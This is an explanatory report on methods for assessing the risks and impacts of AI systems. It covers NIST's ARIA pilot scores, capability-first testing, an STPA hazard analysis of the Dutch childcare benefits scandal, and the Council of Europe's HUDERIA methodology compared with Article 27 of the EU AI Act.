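For the travel application, annotators scored red teaming at 3.52 and the red teamers scored it at 2.24, for an average of 2.88. Field testing scored 2.36 and model testing 0.72, so the overall score was the red teaming average of 2.88. NIST published results for three of the combinations of application and task.

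| Type of test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each one covers a different application and task. Within a column, the results depend heavily on the choice of test. The scripted prompts made the travel application look much less risky than either test with people did, but they gave by far the worst result for the meal planner.

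Greenberg and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated messages poorly, or the prompts may not resemble real requests for help with a meal. The last two are plausible because all eight prompts concern hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and several begin with phrases such as "Ok, thanks", as if continuing a conversation.

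Taking the highest score also let that one test determine the overall result. If NIST had averaged the three types of test, the meal planner would have scored 4.16. There is a good argument for using the maximum in a safety assessment, since strong results elsewhere then cannot offset a serious fault. But a badly designed test or a small sample can also decide the overall score, and Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples.

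### What testers noticed and what the index left out

The results for the TV application show why NIST needed both annotators and users. The median field tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, which produced a risk score of 0. Annotators gave the same tests a score of 3.26 for broken guardrails. Some of the difference may come from cases in which the application withheld permitted information. Viewers also have difficulty recognising a spoiler for an episode they have not seen. Patients have the same difficulty recognising a wrong dose, so a user satisfaction survey is poor evidence that a medical chatbot is safe.

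The expert labels also have problems. Annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times when asked whether an application had broken a guardrail, and could not tell in another 111 cases. The set of labels that NIST calls calibrated has 49 yeses and 218 noes, so the share of violations among definite answers falls from 29% to 18%. For superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Such close agreement between different products doing different tasks suggests that these scores reflect the scoring procedure more than the applications.

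NIST's questionnaire also asked field testers how likely they were to watch the programme, prepare the meal or take the trip, but the published scores do not use their answers. Of the data NIST collected, these answers come closest to measuring the share of outputs that people act on, which made such a difference in the dosage example. The index uses field testers' ratings of helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and satisfaction, and whether they noticed a violation. It therefore measures how well an application performed when people used it, but gives little indication of how likely its errors are to cause harm.

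Greenberg and colleagues based the index on small samples of 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. They did not yet have a method for calculating the uncertainty of a score, and they say the results should not be used to rank models. They make the more modest claim that the tree of scores lets a developer trace a poor result to its source, such as unnatural dialogue or outdated information. The published results support that claim, except for items that hardly vary between products.

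### ARIA in 2026

NIST planned the pilot as a smaller version of a first full evaluation. In June 2026 the programme's document page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only materials from the pilot and a November 2024 workshop. On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The manual suggests that the programme is moving from tests that NIST runs towards a method that others can use.

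Other statements from the agency fit that reading. Mark Przybocki, chief of NIST's Information Access Division, gave an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The article reports that ARIA does not certify products and that later versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance. In August 2026, NIST opened a consultation on a more general method. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the method as a four-stage process for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

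NIST still plans to test models directly. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the agency would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. NIST can run such tests on many models without recruiting anyone. It has so far published a pilot and a manual for field testing, and it is unclear whether organisations will voluntarily pay for field tests.

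### Assessing a country's capacity to cope

ARIA did not attempt the systemic layer. Gandhi and colleagues approach it by assessing the society in which people will use AI. Their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework has three categories. Vulnerability means background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity means the resources available to respond to a shock and recover from it. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term.

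In a scenario where someone uses AI to help prepare a biological attack, poor population health and the presence of terrorist groups would count towards vulnerability. Emergency services and stocks of medicines would count towards coping capacity, and a requirement to screen purchases of synthetic DNA would count towards adaptive capacity. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the screening lowers the scenario's probability and the medicines lower its damage. Both work regardless of which model the attacker used and without the model provider's cooperation.

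Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with publicly available data. They concluded that the country could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, screen purchases of chemical and biological materials, train responders, and get government bodies to follow good cybersecurity practice more consistently. They did not calculate an overall score, partly because nobody has defined adequate resilience to AI risks. Many of their sources were international rankings, and a country can rank near the top and still be badly prepared if most other countries are too.

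The choice of indicators is also provisional. Gandhi and colleagues suggest using the number of GitHub users in a country as a proxy for its supply of cybersecurity professionals, although many of the programmers who share code on the site have no security training. Researchers can't easily check whether a country with better indicators would suffer less, because there have been so few past shocks. A model available over the internet also reaches many countries at once, so a good result for Australia would not settle whether a provider should release it. The framework looks more useful to a government deciding where to spend money than to a company deciding whether a product is safe.

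### Attribution and cost

Weidinger and colleagues accept that systemic effects are difficult to attribute to a single system. Suppose trust in the news falls in the year a company releases a new video generator. An election, rival generators and changes to social networks could each explain part of the fall. A staged release can help, because researchers can compare places that receive the product early with those that receive it later. This comparison works best for local effects, such as a hospital's workload, and badly for misinformation, because a video made in one place soon reaches the others.

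Some systemic effects have no single product responsible for them. If many writers use similar models and their work becomes more alike, each provider may have contributed only slightly to a large overall change. Researchers can measure that change without working out each provider's contribution. This measurement may be enough for a public body deciding whether to respond, but a regulator that wants one company to alter its product has to know how much that company contributed.

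Cost is a more immediate problem. Greenberg and colleagues say that methods like theirs may need substantial investment in studies with people before they produce anything. The methods are also slow. The pilot's red teaming took place in September and October 2024, but NIST didn't publish its report until November 2025, and a provider can replace its model in less time than that.

Some findings, particularly those about people, will still apply after the model is replaced. Users who cannot recognise a spoiler or a wrong dose from one model are likely to have the same difficulty with a new one. A field test can also be small if its purpose is to discover problems rather than measure how common they are. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that a group of 19 testers includes at least one affected person is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. If it affects one user in a thousand, the chance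 is under 2%. A small field test before release is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults. To find rarer ones, the provider has to monitor real use, so some people may come to harm before it notices the problem.

### The case for testing capability first

A developer could object that much of this work is unnecessary. If a model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon, nobody can use it for that purpose in any setting, so the setting does not need to be studied. AI developers already reason partly this way. Gandhi and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds for cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

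The logic is easy to write down. For one scenario, let C mean that the model supplies the dangerous help, U that someone uses it in an attempt to cause harm, and H that the attempt succeeds. The probability that all three happen is

P(C, U, H) = P(C) × P(U | C) × P(H | C, U) ≤ P(C)

The last two factors depend heavily on context, but neither can exceed 1, so if tests show that P(C) is close to zero, the probability of harm by this route is also close to zero, whatever the users and institutions are like. Capability tests are also cheap, repeatable and possible before release. For rare disasters, which can't be studied through experiments with real outcomes, this is a strong argument for testing capabilities first.

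This argument applies only to harms that require a capability. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose, or a system that works badly in some dialects, causes harm because it lacks a capability. For those risks, a low capability score is a reason to study the users more closely. The argument also depends on the test finding a capability that exists. Deployers may later give the model new tools or train it further, so the version in use can do things the tested version could not.

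People may also find weaknesses that scripted prompts miss, although the evidence from ARIA is mixed. Red teaming gave higher risk scores for broken guardrails than the scripts did for the travel application (3.87 against 3.00) and the TV application (5.40 against 5.00), but a lower score for the meal planner (4.24 against 5.33).

The case for testing capability first weakens as models improve, because a model is exempt from further study only while its tests come back negative. Once a model can reliably supply the dangerous help, P(C) is close to 1 and the upper limit is no longer informative. Differences in risk between deployments then come from the other two factors, which cover who has access, how hard the safeguards are to get round, what else an attacker needs and how well a society can respond. An evaluator now has to ask how much the system adds to what people could do without it,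 which researchers call uplift. In November 2026 NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft about measuring it.

Gandhi and colleagues report another research group's argument that controls on models will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards. Even if tests find no danger in one company's model, the public is still exposed to models from other developers.

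A developer can still use capability tests to decide which misuse scenarios need further work. Waiting for a positive result before planning that work would be risky, because recruiting participants and arranging access to a hospital or school can take months, and the company may not have the results until after it releases the model.

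## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a hazard analysis

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A risk-scoring model helped the authority choose whom to investigate, but the repayment rules largely determined how much an accusation hurt parents. Safety engineers have a method for analysing harm caused by software, staff and rules in combination.

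### The benefit and the risk model

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on parliamentary papers and an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, reports that the state reimbursed up to 96% of costs for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. The state paid in advance and calculated the final entitlement later, so a family might have to repay some of the money.

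From 2011 the government took a harder line on suspected fraud, and in 2013 the tax authority introduced a "risk classification model". Its developers compared correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a caseworker, who did not know why the score was high. The authority could suspend a family's payments solely because the model had selected their application.

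One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that this did not make nationality a risk factor. That defence is weak because a yes-or-no question about citizenship divides applicants by nationality. Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

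### Recovery, appeals and consequences

A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, could lead the authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop future benefits. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, a family on the 96% rate receives €11,520, and the parents pay the nursery €100 too little. Under a proportional rule, the authority would reimburse 96% of the €11,900 they spent and reclaim €96. It reclaims the full €11,520 under the all-or-nothing rule, 120 times as much. A richer family on a lower rate, with the same costs and mistake, would owe only €3,996.

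Under another rule, if parents whom the authority labelled as fraudsters had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, officials assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct.

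Parents had difficulty appealing because officials often refused to say what evidence was missing. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld full recovery of benefits for years and changed its interpretation of the law only in October 2019. By then families had fallen into debt and lost their homes, and some parents had divorced.

Estimates of how many people were affected depend on who is included. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) counts more than 26,000 wrongly accused families. Amnesty International reports that 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021, of whom 19,000 had received compensation. About 70,000 children also qualified for payments.

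A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each wrongly accused parent, but complicated procedures delayed many payments. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The two fines, paid with public money, total €6.45 million, which equals 215 minimum compensation payments.

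### Accidents as failures of control

Dobbe's chapter sets out the ideas of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson explains an accident by how the people and devices in charge of a process failed to keep it within safe limits, whereas accident investigators traditionally look for a chain of events that begins with a broken part or a human error. On her view, a system can cause harm even when every part works as its designers intended, so reliable software is not necessarily safe.

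A controller is any person, organisation or device that acts on a process. In Leveson's theory, a controller needs four things for adequate control: goals that include safety limits, the ability to act on the process, the ability to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Many accidents happen because that model does not match the actual process.

Dobbe applied these conditions to the scandal. Officials based decisions on illegitimate inputs, did not understand what a wrong decision would do to a family, and pursued goals that included no safeguards. Dobbe concludes that AI systems "played a central role" in the harm. Amnesty International is more cautious, calling the model a small but important part of the scandal. The repayment rules support the cautious view, because they could have ruined families even if officials had picked them at random.

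Leveson's method for finding such failures is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), STPA differs from fault tree analysis, an older technique, mainly in that it also covers scenarios in which no component fails. Engineers normally use STPA before an accident. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a related method, CAST, for working out afterwards how an accident happened.

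This section applies STPA to the scandal as an illustration, not as a published analysis. It is also written with hindsight, using information that officials did not have in 2013.

### Steps one and two: losses, hazards and the control structure

Analysts begin by listing losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned want to prevent. In this case families could lose their income, home or health, and applicants could suffer unequal treatment because of their nationality. The state could also lose money to people who were not entitled to it. Preventing that loss was the authority's purpose, so officials could easily dismiss an analysis that left it out.

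The analysts then identify hazards that would lead to one of these losses under worst-case conditions. Four stand out:

- The authority withholds or reclaims money to which a family is entitled.
- A family owes more than it can repay.
- A family cannot discover or challenge the grounds for a decision.
- Nationality affects who comes under investigation.

For the second hazard, the worst case might be a family with no savings whose rent is due. The analysts also turn each hazard into a constraint to enforce, such as "the authority must never reclaim more than it overpaid".

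In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, which shows who acts on whom and what information comes back.

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The ministry, through laws and budgets | Harm to families as well as losses to fraud |
| Ministry | The tax authority, through policy and financial targets | How many accusations prove wrong |
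| Tax authority | The model and caseworkers, through risk factors and recovery rules | Complaints, successful appeals and unpaid debts |
| Model | Applications, by approving or selecting them | How serious each error was, and whether the decision survived an appeal |
| Caseworker | A family's payments, through requests for evidence and fraud labels | Reasons for the score, and the family's explanation |
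| Court | The tax authority, by upholding or annulling its decisions | The full file and the effect of repayment |

The family is at the bottom of this structure. It can send documents, complaints and appeals upwards, but it controls almost nothing.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that a decision-support tool becomes a controller when an organisation requires people to follow it. The Dutch model controlled payments even more directly, because when it selected an application, payments were suspended before a caseworker had reviewed it.

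### Steps three and four: unsafe actions and their causes

In the third step, analysts examine how each control action could create a hazard. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists the four standard possibilities, and the scandal includes an example of each.

| How control becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | Officials do not tell a parent which document is missing |
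| Somebody takes an action that creates a hazard | The authority reclaims the whole benefit because of one signature |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Payments stop before a caseworker has checked the application |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | A suspension continues through a dispute that takes years |

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios that explain why a controller would behave this way. A caseworker might receive a high score with no explanation and find an unsigned contract in the file. The caseworker assumes that the score reflects evidence they cannot see, treats the missing signature as confirmation, and labels the parent a fraudster.

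In another scenario, the authority's managers judge the programme by the money it recovers. A wrongful recovery raises that figure as much as a rightful one, so it looks to them like success. If staff also record the application as incorrect and the model is trained on that record, it will give similar families higher scores.

A judge might accept that the parent's error was trivial but believe that the law requires full recovery. The judge upholds the decision, officials take the ruling as proof that their policy is sound, and the ministry sees no need to change the law.

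### What a test of the model would have found

Anyone testing the model for bias would have found the citizenship factor by reading the list of inputs. They could then have measured its effect by comparing how often the model wrongly selected citizens and non-citizens. This would have been a serious finding and a good reason to stop using the model. Removing the factor would not have been enough, because other inputs might correlate with nationality and the investigation of Ghanaian applicants took place outside the model.

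The test's results would have depended on the authority's own records. If officials investigated non-citizens more often, they would have found a larger share of non-citizens' mistakes. The records would then have made non-citizens look riskier than they were, and a test based on those records could have understated the bias.

An accuracy test would have revealed less, because the model predicted which applications were incorrect, not which were fraudulent. Suppose it selected 1,000 applications and every one contained a mistake, but 900 of the mistakes were trivial. There would have been no false positives, yet 900 families could have had to repay everything over a trivial mistake. A more accurate model might have done more harm by finding more of these families.

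Rismani and colleagues describe a similar problem with a Dutch algorithm that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. An audit of the alert alone could show acceptable accuracy and fairness, but a doctor who misunderstands the alert or trusts it too much could still misdiagnose a baby.

### Which safeguards follow

Proportional recovery would have helped most, because it limits the damage no matter how officials select a family. The authority could also have offered instalments to everyone, given caseworkers and parents the reasons for a decision, and reported overturned decisions alongside the money it recovered. Dropping citizenship as a factor and checking the other factors for hidden links to nationality would have addressed the discrimination in the model.

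Two of Leveson's design principles, as Dobbe lists them, support a more gradual approach to suspected errors. Controllers should be able to act in small steps, and to notice and reverse a mistake before its consequences become unacceptable. Continuing to pay families until a caseworker had confirmed a serious problem would have met both principles. It would also have let some dishonest claimants spend money that the state could never recover. STPA makes this conflict between losses visible but provides no way to weigh one against the other.

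### A published analysis of a Dutch welfare tool

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, carried out an STPA of Avola, a tool that caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use to decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written from the law, so it has no training data in which to look for bias. The researchers worked with eight people from the municipality, ombudsman's offices and civil society groups, six of whom added to a map of the system.

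In one scenario, an entry in a government database is out of date. Avola applies the law to the wrong facts, and a caseworker refuses the benefit, believing that the tool simply implements the law. If the family complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The municipality did not track error rates, so it might never notice that the same fault was affecting many people. An ombudsman who investigated would find that the documents mention "legal tests" of the software but do not describe them.

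These scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the scenarios show that the method can find plausible ways that software could cause harm even when it doesn't use machine learning. No benefit recipients took part, and the participants' comments suggest that the method paid too little attention to the people affected. One ombudsman's researcher called the link between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map, and another said that their office cared more about how a citizen was affected than how the system worked.

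### Trials with machine-learning practitioners

Technology companies have little experience with STPA. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on social and ethical risks at six companies, and introduced them to STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, which is older than STPA, analysts list how each part or step can fail and multiply scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

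Many interviewees liked that STPA starts with people and their losses. They were less sure how to draw a boundary around a general-purpose model with many uses. They also said companies reward product teams for launches, so work that might delay a launch gets little support. These were first impressions, since each technique got about five minutes of explanation and ten of discussion.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both techniques to text-to-image products at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and using the product to plan a film. They interviewed eight industry experts and held workshops with 15 artists. One researcher then spent 10 to 12 hours applying each technique to each stage.

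The team identified more than 50 potential hazards and failures without detailed knowledge of the model. Using both techniques, they found that a filter for removing non-English text might delete new English words used by particular social groups. With STPA, they also found problems between teams, such as responsible-AI staff delivering their filtering requirements too late for developers to use. The study did not measure how often any of these problems occurs, so the number of problems does not show how dangerous the products are.

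In their 2024 work, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon studied an insulin-dosing system and the use of image generators for storyboards, as well as the sepsis alert. They found that the four steps transferred to AI but needed some changes. Analysts had to consider losses such as privacy and creativity, and to write scenarios in which retraining or wider use makes old safeguards inadequate.

### Alignment as a multiplier

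The "socio-technical alignment" multiplier (STA) of Flehmig and colleagues would bring interactions of this kind into the risk calculation itself. With f for a scenario's likelihood and c for its consequences, they write:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, with 0 < STA ≤ 2

STA = g(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

The technical term covers matters such as transparency, the human term covers competence and trust, and the organisational term covers training and safety culture. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1 and reduce the estimated risk. Flehmig and colleagues do not specify the function g or its weights.

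In their example of hydrogen refuelling, a model predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. A redesign adds one component to check the model's inputs and another to monitor the model. In the conventional calculation, both count as preventing missed warnings. But operators who do not understand the monitor, or who receive conflicting signals, might respond worse than before. STA would then rise and offset some or all of the benefit.

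The Dutch case exposes a problem with this definition of alignment, which refers to harmonious interaction and a shared objective among the AI system, its operators and the organisation. The tax authority's model, caseworkers and financial targets all favoured finding irregularities and reclaiming money, so they were well aligned in that respect. The unexplained scores would have counted against the technical term in the formula, but the formula leaves out the families. An organisation could therefore improve its STA, and lower its estimated risk, while continuing to mistreat the people it judges.

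### Limits and replies

An STPA depends heavily on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the tax authority had included only the model and its caseworkers, it would have treated full recovery as a fixed rule and missed the most useful safeguard. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon accept that analysts' values affect the result, but argue that a written list of losses makes omissions easier to challenge. They also suggest that analysts with different backgrounds compare their findings. The list helps only if somebody outside the organisation can see it.

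The work also requires inside knowledge. Parents and journalists could not find out how the Dutch model worked, and de Troya and colleagues learned that nobody tracked Avola's error rates only because municipal staff shared an internal assessment. The text-to-image study did find many hazards without details of the model, but its researchers had interviewed people who built and evaluated such products, so access to an organisation may matter more than access to its software.

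STPA does not give the probabilities that Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk requires. According to Dobbe, Leveson defends this by arguing that a low probability guarantees nothing and that a single figure can hide the scenarios behind it. She would rather remove the hazardous state. Her approach is convincing for a simple constraint, such as never reclaiming more than the overpayment. It is less helpful to an official who must choose between expensive safeguards or decide how much fraud to tolerate.

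For new technologies, there may be no good figures for estimating probabilities. One of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 said nobody could tell whether some future risks were 10% or 90% likely. But the Dutch benefit had existed since 2005, and assessors could have derived at least rough frequencies from records of appeals and debts. An assessor can use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate probabilities wherever such records exist.

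Even a good analysis has no effect unless somebody with authority acts on it. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble, but parliament did not appoint its investigative committee until July 2020. The tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it started using the model. Amnesty International called for binding human rights impact assessments during the design, use and evaluation of such systems.

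## The Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on rights

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has published the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Amnesty International wanted to make this kind of assessment compulsory. Any company or public body can use all or part of the method.

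### Origins and the link to the treaty

The Alan Turing Institute's *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, proposed to the Council in September 2021, already combined an analysis of context with consultation, impact assessment and mitigation. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the HUDERIA methodology in February 2025 and the first set of working materials a year later.

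The Council also drew up the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights. States that join must meet the treaty's baseline for managing risks and impacts. They may draw on HUDERIA when designing their own rules, but doing so does not show that they have met their obligations.

The treaty enters into force a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be Council members. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026. In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

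### Context-based risk analysis

The first of HUDERIA's four parts is context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The project team describes the system's purpose, setting and data, and lists the people it may affect. The team then answers 34 questions about risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it.

| Part of the context | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
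| Application | Sector and function; existing regulation; the area, number of people and period affected; past discrimination; vulnerable groups and children; the environment |
| Design and development | Alternatives to AI; maturity of the technology; flaws in the system it replaces; security; data quality and privacy; bias, explainability, testing, performance measures, human oversight and possible repurposing |
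| Deployment | Privacy and profiling; the effect of deployment choices on bias; rights and training of staff; degree of automation; malfunction and misuse; how directly the output shapes a decision |

The questions cover technical surroundings, users and institutions, but none concerns the deployer's budget or targets. A team could answer all 34 questions and still overlook an incentive like the Dutch tax authority's need to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. The Council calls the list open-ended, so a team that thinks of a question about budgets or targets can add it.

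The team next maps possible impacts, using a catalogue of 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law. It makes a first estimate of the impacts' severity and probability, then decides how much further work they justify. If serious effects are unlikely, it can stop there.

At this stage the team also answers what the Council calls "zero questions", which help it decide whether to build or use the system at all. They include whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks.

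### Who takes part, and when

The second part, stakeholder engagement, is optional. A team that chooses to consult people should consider those who face disproportionate risk, are particularly vulnerable to harm, or have little say in how organisations design and use the system. It also examines its own members' backgrounds to find viewpoints it lacks, a step called "positionality reflection". It then sets objectives for the consultation and picks a method that suits the participants, for example by allowing for people without internet access.

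Consultation normally comes after COBRA and before the detailed assessment, although the Council sees benefits in involving people throughout a system's life. This order saves effort on harmless systems, but the team judges the risk before consulting the people affected. If it wrongly rates a system as low-risk, it may never hear from the people who could correct the mistake.

Participants can supply information, comment on possible harms and, where the team thinks it appropriate, help set priorities for mitigation. They have no vote or veto, and the authority or project team decides how the process works. The Council recommends giving participants information they can understand, publishing findings where appropriate, and making a named person or body responsible for each mitigation measure. The April 2026 edition still lacked the planned question lists and sample methods for this part.

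### Grading the impacts

In the third part, risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each impact could occur and grades it on four variables.

| Variable | What the team considers |
|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm would be, and who would suffer it most acutely |
| Scope | How many people it would affect and for how long, what share of each group, and whether effects would accumulate |
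| Reversibility | How far people could return to their earlier situation, and how much effort that would take |
| Probability | How likely the harm is |

The Council divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility, whereas Kaplan and Garrick use a single measure of damage. It prescribes no formula for combining the variables, but suggests that any method should take account of both mild harm to many people and grave harm to a few, which a simple total can hide.

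Canada's federal government uses a more rigid method than HUDERIA for automated decisions about people. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, officials answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and their answers determine which of four levels the project is assigned. Each level has fixed duties, including external peer review at the highest. Fixed scoring makes projects easier to compare. Under HUDERIA, two careful teams could grade the same system differently, but each can adapt the method to its own law and resources.

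### Mitigation and remedy

The fourth part is a mitigation plan. The Council lists measures in order of preference: avoiding the impact, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier situation, and compensating them. Restoration and compensation apply once harm has occurred, and the team may need them alongside measures that prevent further harm.

The plan should name who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, include information for affected people on how to obtain a remedy. It should also set out when the team will review the assessment, because a change in the law, the software or the population can make the original answers wrong.

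### An invented example: screening applicants for social housing

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications a year for social housing. A tool predicts which applicants will fall behind on their rent, and the housing office removes those with the worst scores from the waiting list.

COBRA would identify several risk factors. The decision affects people who need a home, some with children. The city trained the tool on old tenancy records, which show unpaid rent but not the reason for it. Staff rarely reopen a file after a bad score, so in practice the tool makes the decision. The city already ranks applicants by need, so it also has an alternative.

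To map the impacts, the team looks up housing in the Council's list of sectors. The entry for housing provided by the private sector lists dignity, non-discrimination, and health and social protection. It omits privacy and children, which appear under public infrastructure, the entry that covers housing as a public service. A team that read only the private-sector entry could miss these two obvious concerns.

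The team consults staff at a women's refuge, who explain that violent partners often run up debts in an applicant's name. The team then checks its records and finds that the tool wrongly removes 60 of the 400 applicants who are fleeing violence and 140 of the other 9,600. The overall error rate is 2%, but it is 15% for applicants fleeing violence and about 1.5% for the rest.

The scale of the harm is severe for someone who returns to a violent home. Its scope is 200 people a year, heavily concentrated in one small group. The office can put an applicant back on the list but cannot undo an injury. To estimate the probability of injury, the team would need to know how many rejected applicants returned to violent homes.

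Scope in HUDERIA includes the share of a group that suffers an impact, known as the level of exposure. The 15% figure is also the average chance that the tool wrongly removes an applicant from that group. A team that scored the figure under both scope and probability, and then multiplied the scores, would count it twice.

| Measure | Wrongly removed, fleeing violence | Wrongly removed, others | Total |
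|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Staff check every removal and catch 75% of errors | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| The tool ignores debts from a home shared with a violent partner | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| The office uses scores only to offer help with rent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the office keeps using the tool to remove applicants, staff checks prevent more errors overall than ignoring the debts does, but ignoring the debts helps the people in greatest danger slightly more. The city could do both. The Council's order of preference favours the last option, which avoids wrongful removals altogether by no longer using the tool to remove applicants. This might leave the city with more unpaid rent, and the team should include that cost when it weighs the tool's benefits against its risks.

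If the office has removed someone wrongly, it could restore their place on the list, offer them the next suitable home and provide temporary accommodation. Compensation could cover the extra rent they paid elsewhere. Applicants can use these remedies only if they know about them, so the refusal letter has to give the reasons in plain language and explain how to appeal.

### Does participation change the assessment?

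In the example, consultation revealed a problem that the tenancy records did not show. Real consultations may reveal less. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page says that engagement improves the risk analysis and builds trust, but cites no evidence for either claim.

The study of the Avola welfare tool offers a little evidence on the first, since participants' additions to the map changed the analysis. But the participants were not benefit recipients, and a fuller map doesn't show that the municipality changed how it treats families.

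A consultation could make people trust a system more even if the team ignored everything they said. To guard against such misplaced trust, a team could record its grades and planned measures before it consults anyone, then publish what it changed afterwards and why it rejected the other suggestions. An outsider would still have to check that the software and the office's procedures include the changes.

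Even this would not show that participation prevented harm. A better test would compare similar projects with and without consultation and count the harms each team failed to foresee.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU has declared that it will apply the Framework Convention to private companies through the AI Act. Article 27 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

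The assessment must contain:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the measures to take if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaint procedures

The deployer must keep the assessment up to date and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval. The European Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire for deployers.

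| | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory from 2 December 2027 |
| Who carries it out | Any public or private organisation | Certain deployers of high-risk systems |
| Subject | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights |
| Grading | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability | No set variables |
| Affected people | Optional consultation | No duty to consult them |

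Article 27 would probably apply to a city that used the housing tool to decide who was eligible. The city would have to identify the groups at risk, but it could do so without speaking to any applicants, and it might not recognise those fleeing violence as a separate group.

Article 27 also lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work when two offices use the same tool in the same way, but it can lead to the portability trap, because another city may have different applicants, or staff who check the scores more carefully.

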